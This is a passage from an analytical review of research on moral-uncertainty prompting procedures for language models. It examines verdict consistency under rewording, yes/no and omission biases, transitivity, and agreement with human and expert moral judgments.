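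Private ballots can reduce conformity by preventing delegates from copying earlier votes, but the preceding discussion can still influence how they vote. Keshmirian and colleagues' agents gave their final ratings in private, and the groups' ratings still differed from those of single models. Voting privately before any discussion avoids this influence but also removes the bargaining, leaving a simple vote weighted by credence.

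Another reply is to use different models as delegates, so that they don't all share the same biases. This improved the private votes in Todorov and colleagues' study, but the five models still agreed on almost everything after talking. Mixing models is also unfair to some theories, because in a simultaneous debate GPT-4.1 would hardly ever switch away from its assigned theory, while Gemini 2.0 Flash often would. To correct for this, an experimenter would have to rotate the theories among the models and average the results. Pooling separate ratings, as Yuan and colleagues did, avoids conformity altogether but leaves no room for compromise.

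The bluntest way to prevent conformity is to forbid delegates from changing their position. *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024) did this in its debate prompts. One model chose an option, the other had to defend the opposite one with a firmness of "3 out of 3", and both had to stick to their choices. However, this also fixes every vote before the debate starts.

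A better version might hold each delegate to its theory but let it choose how to vote. Each delegate would score the options privately before the debate and could then vote only for those above a minimum on its own scale, much like the threshold in Ouwerx and colleagues' design. A strict deontologist could accept shouting a warning but could never vote to push the man, no matter how many utilitarians had spoken first. The minimum would need care, because a delegate that set it very high could refuse every compromise.

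## Consistency when the same dilemma is worded differently

A delegate may have good reason to change her vote after hearing an argument, but relabeling "Case 1" as "(A)" gives a model no good reason to change its verdict. No published study appears to have run any of the three procedures on several wordings of the same dilemmas. The available evidence covers how much models' verdicts vary with wording when no procedure is used, how much ordinary reasoning changes their verdicts, and how a few prompts that resemble part of a procedure affect them.

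### Invariance, responsiveness and transitivity

Consistency can mean at least three things. A verdict is *invariant* if it stays the same when only the framing changes. It is *responsive* if it changes when a morally relevant fact changes, for instance when the side track in a trolley problem is empty. A set of choices is *transitive* if some ranking fits all of them. No ranking fits the choices of someone who thinks lying is worse than stealing, stealing is worse than breaking a promise, and breaking a promise is worse than lying.

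A test made up only of rewordings couldn't distinguish a careful model from one that always answers "leave the lever alone", even when nobody is on the side track. A scaffold that always produced the *word* "no" would fail that test, because its verdict would reverse when the question changed from whether to pull the lever to whether to leave it alone.

Making a model more consistent in one way can make it less consistent in another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model on moral argumentation that the model scored itself. After training, the model's verdicts varied less with the order of presentation, but it accepted the user's framing of a problem more often, in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. When the model without this training had four chosen examples in its prompt, its verdicts varied even less with order, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.

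Responsiveness is harder to test because theories disagree about which facts matter. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists features that shift people's judgments of what is permissible, including how emotional a case is, how close the people in it are, and how directly the agent acts. If the person on the side track is the agent's sister, a utilitarian verdict should stay the same, but a care ethicist's may well change. An experimenter has to know which theory a scaffold applies before counting a changed verdict as a mistake.

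### Inaction, "no" and the labels on the options

Without a moral-uncertainty procedure, language models tend to favor inaction. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with 285 people from a representative US sample on 13 dilemmas. The models endorsed inaction more often than the people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). Unlike the people, they were also biased towards answering "no", even when a question was reworded so that the same verdict required a "yes". Both biases reappeared with reworded dilemmas and with everyday ones from "Am I the Asshole". They were strong in a version of Llama 3.1 trained as a chatbot, but not in the version without that training. A moral-uncertainty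 procedure may therefore have to counteract biases that chatbot training introduced.

A model's lean towards "no" can come from its moral judgment, the word itself or the answer's position on the page. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang (2026) separated these causes using 20 dilemmas, ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, and 1.35 million trials. For each dilemma, p₊ is the probability that a model endorses the option with the better consequences when endorsing it requires a "yes", and p₋ is the probability when it requires a "no". The bias is p₊ − p₋, which is 0 if the form of the question makes no difference.

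For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the average was −0.91, close to the minimum of −1. About −0.70 of that came from the word itself and −0.21 from the order in which the prompt printed the two answers. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning scored only −0.08, so it would pass the usual test. But when the answers were labeled A and B, it leaned +0.42 towards the affirmative answer, whichever letter stood for it, so it tended to approve when asked whether it approved and to oppose when asked whether it opposed.

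These biases mattered most in close cases. Models gave the same verdict on both forms of a question when they leaned strongly one way, but often gave different verdicts when they were nearly indifferent. Almost any model would therefore look consistent on a set of easy dilemmas. A scaffold could also raise a model's consistency score just by making it more decisive, without making it less sensitive to wording.

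Haonan Huang also tried letting models state their decision in free text, which a second model then classified. The models committed to an option in 97.5% of answers, and two families of classifying models agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. This format is promising for testing a scaffold because it removes the printed labels without losing many verdicts.

Labels can make a model appear to have moral preferences. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an earlier study that had put Moral Machine dilemmas to language models. With Llama 2, they reproduced its results almost exactly. Then they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", which often reversed the model's choices. They also found that the earlier study had distributed the characters unevenly between the two cases. If 60% of the "Case 1" options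 spare the elderly, for example, a model that always answers "Case 1" will seem to favor the elderly. When Oh and Demberg balanced the cases, some models chose more or less at random on several of the features.

### Retelling the story and moving the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who also ran the blame debates between pairs of models, conducted the largest test of rewording. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), four models assigned blame in 2,939 stories from "Am I the Asshole", then judged versions in which another model had changed a trivial detail or retold the story from a different point of view. On a smaller sample, the researchers changed the instructions instead of the story.

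| Share of verdicts that changed | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial edit | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| New point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to system prompt | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% | 22.5% |
| No instructions at all | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% | 55% |
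| Any disagreement in three identical runs | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the last row as a noise floor and conclude that trivial edits barely matter. The row probably overstates the noise, because it counts a story if any of three runs differed, whereas an edited story gets only one new verdict, which the researchers compare with the majority of the three. If a story could plausibly get either of two verdicts, a new run of the unedited story would differ from that majority between a third and two-thirds as often as the three runs disagree. That averages 3 to 6% of the time, so the 7.5% rate for trivial edits suggests that they do have a small effect.

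The effect of changing the instructions may be smaller than it looks. The researchers balanced that sample across four kinds of verdict, so it contained many more stories in which nobody or everybody was to blame, and those verdicts were the least stable. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, which was the most stable verdict. The 22.8% and 7.5% figures therefore come from different mixtures of stories. There were also five possible verdicts, and 42% of the changes caused by edits to the story did not affect whether the narrator was blamed or cleared, so a yes-or-no dilemma would probably produce fewer changes.

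Even so, these results are a serious problem for anyone evaluating a scaffold. All three procedures require reasoning before the verdict, and a developer would often put them in the system prompt. Either change can alter verdicts even without a moral procedure. Anyone who compared a parliament prompt with a plain question would therefore attribute effects of the layout to the parliament. A better control would have the same layout and roughly the same length, but ask for something morally neutral, such as a summary of the facts.

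One of the edited stories shows how hard it can be to separate framing from evidence. A man questions his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious, and asks whether he was wrong. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the last line was changed to "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of them blamed him. The events are the same, but a man who sees nothing wrong with questioning her may be a little more overbearing than one who has doubts. Few people would think this difference justifies reversing the verdict, though it is slightly more relevant than the label on an option.

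### Choices that no ranking fits

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested transitivity in five models with their reasoning turned off. Each question described two wrongs, such as a physical injury and an act of disloyalty, and asked which was worse. The questions covered all 21 pairings of seven kinds of wrong. The researchers used six sets of examples of different severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 altogether. They took the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of sampling it repeatedly.

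The easiest standard required that a single ranking predict the more probable answer in every pair, and 36 of the 60 sets met it. A model that answered at random would meet it about once in 416 attempts, because only 7! = 5,040 of the 2²¹ = 2,097,152 ways to answer the 21 questions fit a ranking. A stricter standard required a probability of at least 0.9 for the higher-ranked wrong in every pair. Only eight sets met it, six of them from GPT-5.2.

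Another standard allows for a model that holds several rankings and draws one at random for each question. This is how a model would behave if it picked a theory by lottery, with chances equal to its credences, and every theory had its own complete ranking. The probability of choosing x over y would then be the total credence of the theories that rank x above y. Whatever the credences are, the probabilities must satisfy

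P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

for any three options, along with some further conditions when there are more than five options. Just 13 of the 60 sets passed. Wasson and colleagues didn't ask the models to use a lottery, so this isn't evidence that a model would fail to follow one. It does count against the idea that these models, when left alone, already choose as if they were dividing their credence among several well-ordered theories.

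Printing the pairs in reverse order changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok went from treating physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs to treating it as the second least bad. A test of transitivity alone can miss this problem. If a model always picks whichever wrong comes first, and the experimenter always prints the seven kinds in the same sequence, the choices will fit a perfect ranking that matches the printed order.

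Averaging can hide both problems. After pooling all 12 sets for each model, Wasson and colleagues found orderly and very similar rankings in four of the five, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. None of the pooled rankings matched any of the individual sets. A made-up example shows how this can happen:

| Probability of judging | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
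| x worse than y | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| y worse than z | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| x worse than z | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

Each set goes round in a circle, but the average ranks x as worst and z as least bad.

Some scaffolds cannot produce circular choices, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Expected choiceworthiness gives every option a number, which ranks the options as long as the scores and credences stay fixed. "My favorite theory" uses the ranking of the theory with the highest credence. A vote weighted by credence can produce circular choices even if the model makes no mistakes, because with three theories, a different two can outvote the third on each pair of options. So can expected choiceworthiness if the prompt rescales the scores separately for every pair of options, since with two options that turns the calculation into a vote.

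### What thinking changes without a moral procedure

A scaffold makes a model write more before it answers, and the extra writing could change the verdict regardless of the scaffold's content. The best available estimate of this effect comes from *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026). Five models answered 100 scenarios three times each with their built-in reasoning off (or at its minimum, for Gemini) and three times with it on. Madur compared the majority verdicts in the two settings, and also the ethical theory each model picked from a list as the one it was using.

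| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Named theory changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Some of this small effect may be noise, because the verdict varied among three identical runs on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. Even without noise, Claude's result would provide little evidence about reasoning, since 33 tokens is about two sentences.

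To allow for these changes, an experimenter testing a scaffold needs to compare its verdicts with those from thinking alone, scenario by scenario. Subtracting one overall percentage from the other isn't enough. Suppose a scaffold changes 15% of Qwen's yes-or-no verdicts compared with instant answers, and thinking alone changes 9%. If the scaffold changes all the verdicts that thinking does and some others, the two conditions differ on 6% of scenarios. If the scaffold and thinking change entirely different verdicts, the conditions differ on 24%.

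Every model Madur tested gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten reworded pairs in both modes. This is compatible with the instability that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found, because Madur used newer models, yes-or-no verdicts and many textbook cases. Ten pairs are also too few for a precise estimate, since one missed pair lowers the score by ten points.

Thinking seemed to help when only someone's nationality, religion or a similar characteristic changed. DeepSeek's verdicts differed within three of ten groups of such scenarios without thinking and within one with it. For both GPT-5.5 and Qwen, the number fell from two to one. With thinking, the models also agreed somewhat more on the 21 scenarios that had divided them, but they were no longer unanimous on four others.

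For "my favorite theory", the named theory changed more often than the verdict in all five models (last column of the table). If the theory determined the verdict, the verdict should have changed whenever the old and new theories disagreed. The two theories may have agreed in most cases where the model switched between them. The models may also have reached a verdict first and then picked a theory to fit it, particularly as the prompt asked for the verdict before the theory.

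### Prompts that ask for a principle first

The closest test of scaffolds and framing is *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), which uses two versions of each of 218 dilemmas, written so that doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer. A friend will put it out of its misery if asked in the first version, and will do so unless stopped in the second. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer "yes" to asking the friend and "no" to stopping the friend. Two "no" answers count as omission bias, and two "yes" answers as action bias.

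Eight small or older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, answered moral dilemmas under five prompts. The baseline prompt allowed only a yes or no. The others asked the model to reason step by step, to state a moral principle in one sentence and then apply it, to give a tentative answer and the best case against it, or to imagine the reverse of the situation and judge it before giving a final answer.

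| Prompt | "No" twice | "Yes" twice | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| Principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Argue the opposite | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Imagine the reverse | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

The prompt that made models imagine the reversed case left them less consistent than coin flips, which would be consistent half the time. Lee, Song and colleagues suggest that the harmful prompts reduced consistency because they asked for a tentative answer first, and the models then defended an early preference for inaction. This explanation fits the data, but no condition tested it directly, for instance by asking for a principle after a tentative answer.

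Principle-first prompting is indirect evidence about "my favorite theory". The model commits to one principle and then applies it, but the principle needn't come from a theory, and the prompt doesn't require credences. The average result also includes a large drop on Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, where consistency fell from 45.9% to 10.4%. Among the other seven models, consistency averaged 76.4% with a principle, 74.2% with step-by-step reasoning and 66.3% with neither. Even without Llama 3.1 8B, principle-first prompting therefore improved on step-by-step reasoning by only about two points.

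The poor result from arguing the opposite may not count against a parliament, even though the method somewhat resembles a debate between two delegates. One model argued both sides after it had already given an answer, and neither side represented a moral theory. A parliament prompt could avoid the first problem by having the delegates speak before the model gives any verdict.

The scoring is unfair to some theories. Suppose the trolley problem is reversed, so that the trolley is already heading for the one person and pulling the lever would send it towards the five. A utilitarian pulls the lever in the original case but not in the reversed one. A deontologist who thinks it wrong to redirect a deadly threat towards anyone doesn't pull it in either case. The method counts this as omission bias, even though she has applied one rule consistently. A scaffold that made a model follow such a theory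 faithfully would lower the model's score.

This objection doesn't apply to every pair of "no" answers. In one dilemma about an old debt to a rich relative, the first question is whether to start repaying it, and the second is whether to cancel a transfer that will repay it tomorrow. It's hard to think of a theory that implies "no" to both. An experimenter could address the problem by working out in advance what each theory implies for both versions, then comparing the model's answers with those implications.

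### One theory in three wordings

*Incoherent by Design?* tests whether a model reasons coherently when the theory stays the same and the wording changes. Nokhiz and colleagues used four scenarios, with three differently worded prompts for each of three theories. They translated the answers into formal logic, with help from Gemini and human annotators, and checked each pair of answers for contradictions. They found contradictions in 9 of 36 pairs for deontology. For utilitarianism, their table shows 7 of 36, or 19%, although they give the average as 22%.

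The headline figure of 78% represents seven of nine pairs in one deontological scenario, about whether to lie to a dying mother with dementia who keeps asking for her late husband. One prompt said that lying to her would violate a universal duty to tell the truth. Another said that telling her the truth would put a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both are deontological, but they stress different duties and ask about opposite acts, so a model that answered them differently wouldn't necessarily be incoherent.

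In the published example, Llama's first answer made the rightness of the choice depend on motives and consequences, and its second made it depend on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count these answers as conflicting because the two conditions aren't equivalent, but this isn't clearly a contradiction. Both answers were sympathetic to the lie without quite endorsing it, so a study that recorded only verdicts might have found no change. The experiment also didn't repeat runs to measure how often two answers to the *same* prompt would conflict, and its prompts hinted at each theory without naming it. It gives some reason to doubt that small models give consistent reasons, but it doesn't show how often their verdicts change under a fixed theory.

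### An illustration with noisy scores

A calculation can at least illustrate how unstable each procedure would be if a model's scores varied from one wording to the next. The figures here are illustrative, not experimental results. In the lever case, pulling the lever scores −2 under deontology, +4 under utilitarianism and +1 under contractualism, and the credences in these theories are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, respectively. Each score varies independently and normally around these values, with a standard deviation of 1, while leaving the lever alone always scores 0.

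Under expected choiceworthiness, the total for pulling averages +0.7, with a standard deviation of √(0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20²), or about 0.60, so it falls below zero about 12% of the time. The verdict of "my favorite theory" depends only on deontology's score, which has to rise by two standard deviations to change it, and this happens about 2% of the time. The verdict of a credence-weighted vote changes about 16% of the time, nearly always because contractualism's weak support for pulling turns negative.

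The comparison looks different if the stated credences vary as well.

| Share of verdicts that change | Only scores vary | Credences also vary by 0.05 | Credences also vary by 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | 12% | 14% | 17% |
| My favorite theory | 2% | 10% | 21% |
| Credence-weighted vote | 16% | 26% | 35% |

The amounts in the headings are standard deviations for each credence before the credences are rescaled to sum to 1. "My favorite theory" becomes much less consistent because a small shift in credences can change which theory is the favorite, while the same shift barely changes the total under expected choiceworthiness.

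The 2% figure also depends on how low pulling scores under deontology. If the score were −0.5 instead of −2, "my favorite theory" would change its verdict about 31% of the time and expected choiceworthiness about 1%. Neither rule is inherently steadier, so an experiment on a single dilemma could easily make the wrong one look steadier.

If errors are independent, scoring each option four times and averaging the scores would lower the rate for expected choiceworthiness from 12% to about 1%. But a framing effect such as omission bias may push every theory's score in the same direction. If the three scores rose and fell together, the rate would be about 24%, and repeating the same wording would not reduce it. The experimenter would have to average over different wordings, including ones that reverse which outcome follows from doing nothing.

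## Agreement with ordinary people and with philosophers

A scaffold could make a model's verdicts perfectly steady and still lead it to conclusions that almost everybody rejects, so researchers also compare verdicts with human judgment. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a full version of any of the three procedures on moral dilemmas. The evidence again comes from prompts that resemble part of one. The studies also use "agreement" in quite different senses, and a prompt can improve one kind of agreement while worsening another.

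### What a model can agree with

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can afford to help pay for a brother's graduate school but has two children and would rather not. Suppose 60 out of 100 people find the refusal acceptable. The *majority label* is "acceptable", and a study that uses this label counts any other answer as wrong. The *spread* of opinion is the 60–40 split. People also give *reasons*, such as that a parent owes more to their children than to a brother, and a model might reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Expert judgment* is what philosophers think of the case or of the quality of the model's reasoning.

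Now suppose that a model answers the question 100 times without a scaffold and 100 times with one.

| | Answers "acceptable" | Most common verdict | Distance from people's 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the scaffold | 45% | Unacceptable | 15 points |
| With the scaffold | 100% | Acceptable | 40 points |

The scaffold changes the model's verdict from wrong to right when it is scored against the majority label. But the model now matches the spread of people's answers much less closely, because it never gives the answer that 40% of people would give.

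It's unclear whether to judge a model by how closely its verdicts match the spread of public opinion or by how often they agree with individual people. If people split 60 to 40 on a dilemma, a model that matched the split exactly would agree with a randomly chosen person 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while one that always sided with the majority would agree 60% of the time. "My favorite theory" and expected choiceworthiness give the same verdict on every run if the credences and scores stay fixed, so they can't reproduce a split in opinion. Proportional chances voting can reproduce it if credence is divided the same way as opinion, but it would then give 40% of users the minority's answer.

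Models tend to be too decisive even without a scaffold. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, larger models roughly share the preferences of visitors to the Moral Machine but express them almost deterministically, whereas people's preferences are more graded.

### Prompts that bring verdicts closer to the label

The same survey describes a 2022 experiment in which Jin and colleagues used a language model to predict people's judgments about breaking rules. Prompts that led the model through explicit steps gave better predictions than plain prompts. Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, ran a much larger test, with 12 open models of 3 to 123 billion parameters and four datasets. Value Kaleidoscope pairs situations with values and has labels from GPT-4, with checks by people. UniMoral contains real-world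 scenarios with annotators' judgments. The third dataset consisted of the harder deontology items from ETHICS, and the fourth was MoralCoT, a set of 148 short cases about matters such as cutting in line and damaging property.

The simplest prompt asked only for a verdict, and another asked for reasons first. Other prompts paired one of four value systems with one of eight ethical theories, and Chakraborty and colleagues tried all 32 pairs on two of the models. The best pair combined the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values with care ethics, which stresses empathy and responsibility within relationships. It averaged 62.7%, against 62.3% for a pair that included deontology. The researchers also compared six reasoning strategies, such as listing the people affected or imagining a different outcome. The best was to derive the verdict from first principles.

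They then ran the two winning prompts on all 12 models. The table averages the accuracy of the 12 models on each dataset.

| Dataset | Verdict only | Reasons first | Schwartz and care ethics | First principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS (deontology) | 59.1% | 63.5% | 61.4% | 67.7% |
| Value Kaleidoscope | 68.5% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| UniMoral | 63.8% | 65.7% | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| MoralCoT | 58.3% | 61.6% | 63.1% | 67.2% |

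In a regression that allowed for differences between models and datasets, asking for reasons scored 3.6 points higher than asking for a bare verdict, the care-ethics prompt 3.7 points higher, and the first-principles prompt 7.3 points higher. The value system and moral theory in the care-ethics prompt therefore added almost nothing, on average, beyond asking for reasons. This fits the experiment by Huang, Kwak and An, in which a model was about as accurate when committed to one theory as with an ordinary free-form prompt.

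On ETHICS, the care-ethics prompt did worse than plain reasoning for eight of the 12 models. That is understandable, since the models had to judge whether an excuse releases someone from a duty, and empathy does not help much with that. A prompt based on deontology might have done better there and worse elsewhere. On Value Kaleidoscope, the first-principles prompt did worse than plain reasoning for five models, including the three largest.

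The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Chakraborty and colleagues chose the winning prompts by their scores on the same four datasets. They also say both that smaller models benefit most and that larger ones do. Their figures support neither claim, since the first-principles prompt scored about 7 points higher than asking for only a verdict in small, medium and large models.

Neither winning prompt is close to a full moral-uncertainty procedure. The care-ethics prompt is a fixed-theory prompt with a list of values attached, and the first-principles prompt lets the model pick its own principles without assigning credences to them. Asking for reasons alone accounts for about half of the best prompt's gain, so plain reasoning is again the right baseline for testing a scaffold.

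Letting the model choose its own theories has had mixed results. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, three models selected from 37 grounds before answering. On a multilingual set of rule-breaking cases with clear yes-or-no answers, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 63.0 to 67.1 but did not help the other two models. On MoCa, a dataset where the correct answer can also be "ambiguous", selecting grounds first lowered all three models' scores, by between 0.8 and 6.4 points.

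### Dilemmas that divide people

Most of these datasets keep a single correct answer for each item, but Russo and colleagues kept the whole distribution of opinion. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 on the forum "Am I the Asshole" and had GPT-4o-mini retell them without the forum's typical phrasing. To make models less likely to recognize the stories from their training data, they kept only the 7.2% that GPT-4o-mini never identified as coming from the forum. The resulting Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, or about 32 per dilemma.

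Ten models from six families answered each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. The share of people who found the behavior acceptable differed from the share of model answers that did by an average of about 25 percentage points for the OpenAI models, 28 for the Claude models and 22 for a pool of answers from all ten. The gap was small where more than 90% of people agreed, but rose to about 34 points for the OpenAI models and 30 for the pool where opinion was close to evenly split. Telling a model to answer as a forum member of a particular age and gender gave a gap similar to the Claude models'.

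Part of this pattern comes from how the gap is measured. A model that always gave the majority's answer would differ from the human share by 5 percentage points where 95% of people agree and by 45 points where 55% do. The result is therefore good evidence that models don't reproduce divided opinion, but weaker evidence that they misjudge hard cases.

The models' reasons were also less varied than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in people's and models' explanations into 60 types. Nine of the ten most common were the same for both groups, but the models' top ten made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

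One prompt closed most of the gap. For each answer, a program randomly drew a few values, weighted by how often people mention them on that topic, and the model had to judge the case in light of those values. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 24 to 11 on 300 new dilemmas. Profiles based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into six broad groups such as fairness and loyalty, didn't narrow the gap. Those profiles were also random, so variety alone can't explain the gain, although *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, shows that more random sampling also narrows the gap.

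This is the closest thing to evidence about proportional chances voting, since both methods let a moral outlook influence the verdict with a probability that reflects its weight. But the outlooks here are combinations of values, the weights come from how often people mention them, and there is no bargaining. Researchers could easily make the same comparison by drawing a moral theory instead for each answer, in proportion to its credence. The failure of the moral-foundations profiles is a reason to doubt that three or four broad theories would work as well as 60 specific values.

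Russo and colleagues' most impressive result, a drop in the gap from 31 points to 5 in the most divided dilemmas, needs some caution. With 32 answers per dilemma, even a model whose probability of answering "acceptable" exactly equaled the human share would miss that share by about 7 points on average from sampling error alone, so a gap of 5 is lower than independent sampling should normally produce. A fair coin would also do well on these dilemmas, missing by about 8 points, though it would do very badly wherever people agree.

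Matching a distribution over many runs doesn't help a user who asks once. Russo and colleagues merged several value profiles into a single answer and had 100 participants compare it with an ordinary one. Participants preferred the merged answer in 51.6% of comparisons. They rated it clearly higher for covering different views, but most did not seem to care much about that coverage.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found a similar pattern in choices about which patient should receive a transplant. Models often agreed with the majority in clear cases but differed sharply from people when the trade-offs were contested. They also tended to give a single recommendation even where people persistently disagreed.

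### The same verdict for different reasons

Models' labels can closely match people's even when their reasons don't. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five subsets. Three people and seven models judged each item and, for three of the subsets, picked reasons from a fixed list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human label on 88.3 to 88.9% of items.

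Two people agreed with each other on 88.1% of labels, but comparing the models with that figure makes them look slightly better relative to a person than they are. If every item had three usable labels, each person would have matched the majority about 94% of the time, partly because their own vote counted towards it. The models' agreement with people is still close, as one would expect from a dataset that leaves out real dilemmas.

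The next table shows how much the chosen reasons overlapped. In the two rows on principles, people and models could choose more than one, so the figure is the number of principles that both chose divided by the number that at least one chose. The other rows show how often two judges picked the same option.

| Reasons given | Two people | A person and a model | Two of the three leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
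| Everyday wrongs: principles | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Duties and excuses: principles | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Duties and excuses: what is wrong with the excuse | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Justice: what the claim rests on | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

People overlap little with models, as Machidon and colleagues emphasize, but they also overlap little with each other. On the principles behind duties, people differ from one another almost as much as they differ from the models. The leading models stand out mainly because they resemble each other so closely.

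The differences are also systematic, so ordinary disagreement between people wouldn't explain them. In one item, someone who ought to pay at a toll booth says, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models marked it as morally wrong. Across the items about duties, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. People also cited promise-keeping much more often than the models did.

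Such differences can matter in new cases. In one, someone who is supposed to walk the dog gives the excuse that he walked it yesterday. All three people rejected this as irrelevant. A model that judges excuses by whether they are wicked might accept it, because walking a dog isn't wicked, and one of the smaller models did accept it. But the model's stated reason may not have caused its verdict, and Machidon and colleagues don't assume that it did.

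A moral-uncertainty procedure would probably change a model's reasons more than its verdicts. The model would write about utilitarianism and contractualism, while people talk about trust and broken promises. An experimenter who compared the model's reasons with people's would then find less agreement, even if every verdict stayed the same. That wouldn't necessarily be a fault, because a user who asks for theory-by-theory reasoning presumably doesn't want the model to imitate ordinary talk.

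### Comparing models with philosophers

The main studies involving experts look at models' reasoning rather than whether their verdicts agree with philosophers', which would be the simplest test. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) gave six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five tasks in sequence: identify the morally relevant features of a case, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each mattered, reach an overall judgment, and say what else they would need to know. This sequence is itself a scaffold. The points resemble credences, but they are assigned to features of the case, and no formula combines them. The study had no condition without the tasks, so it can't show whether they helped.

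In the first experiment, 590 people compared answers to 12 published cases. The respondents included no philosophers. No model did significantly worse than the non-experts on any task, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five. On the task of identifying relevant features, people would prefer GPT-4o's answer to a non-expert's an estimated 58% of the time.

The second experiment used 12 new cases written in neutral language, with irrelevant details left in. Claude, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model now did significantly worse than non-experts at finding the relevant features. For Claude, the implied rate of preference fell to about 41%. An appendix to the 2025 version of *Discerning What Matters* explains that published cases make these features easier to find by cutting background detail, using words like "steal" and "lie", and ending with a direct question. Trolley problems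 do all of this, so they can't show whether a scaffold helps a model notice what matters. Scoring the options under five theories won't correct for a relevant feature, such as a promise, that the model has overlooked.

Professional philosophers in the second experiment did no better than the non-experts on any task. This doesn't show that they lack expertise, because the judges were members of the public, who may not reward what philosophers do well. Kilov and colleagues also used the best of four to six non-expert answers for each published case and the best of three philosophers' answers for each new case. They used only the first answer from each model. If they had as many non-expert answers to choose from in the second experiment, this selection favored the non-experts over the philosophers and both groups over the models.

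*MoReBench* (2025) had philosophers set the standard directly. Its 53 experts, most of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, each weighted from −3 to +3. For example, an answer might gain points for noticing a particular conflict or lose them for giving harmful advice. Another model then checked which criteria each answer met. Leading models of 2025 met about 81% of the criteria on avoiding harm but only 48% of those on weighing considerations against each other. Expected choiceworthiness and the moral parliament are methods for this weighing, so one would hope for the largest improvement there, but no one has tested them on this benchmark.

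The criteria do not favor a particular verdict. For 30 of the scenarios, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, which is not a significant difference. The criteria are therefore suitable for contested dilemmas, but a scaffold could raise a model's score without bringing its verdicts any closer to those of ordinary people or philosophers.

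Differences in length make answers hard to compare, because a parliament prompt produces a long text that has more chances to meet a criterion. *MoReBench* therefore also reports a second score, which is the first score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average number of characters. Suppose a plain answer of 1,000 characters scores 40 and a parliamentary debate of 5,000 characters scores 60. After the correction, the plain answer still scores 40 and the debate scores 12. The two scores rank the prompts in opposite orders in this example, so an experimenter would have to choose one in advance or ask for answers of equal length.

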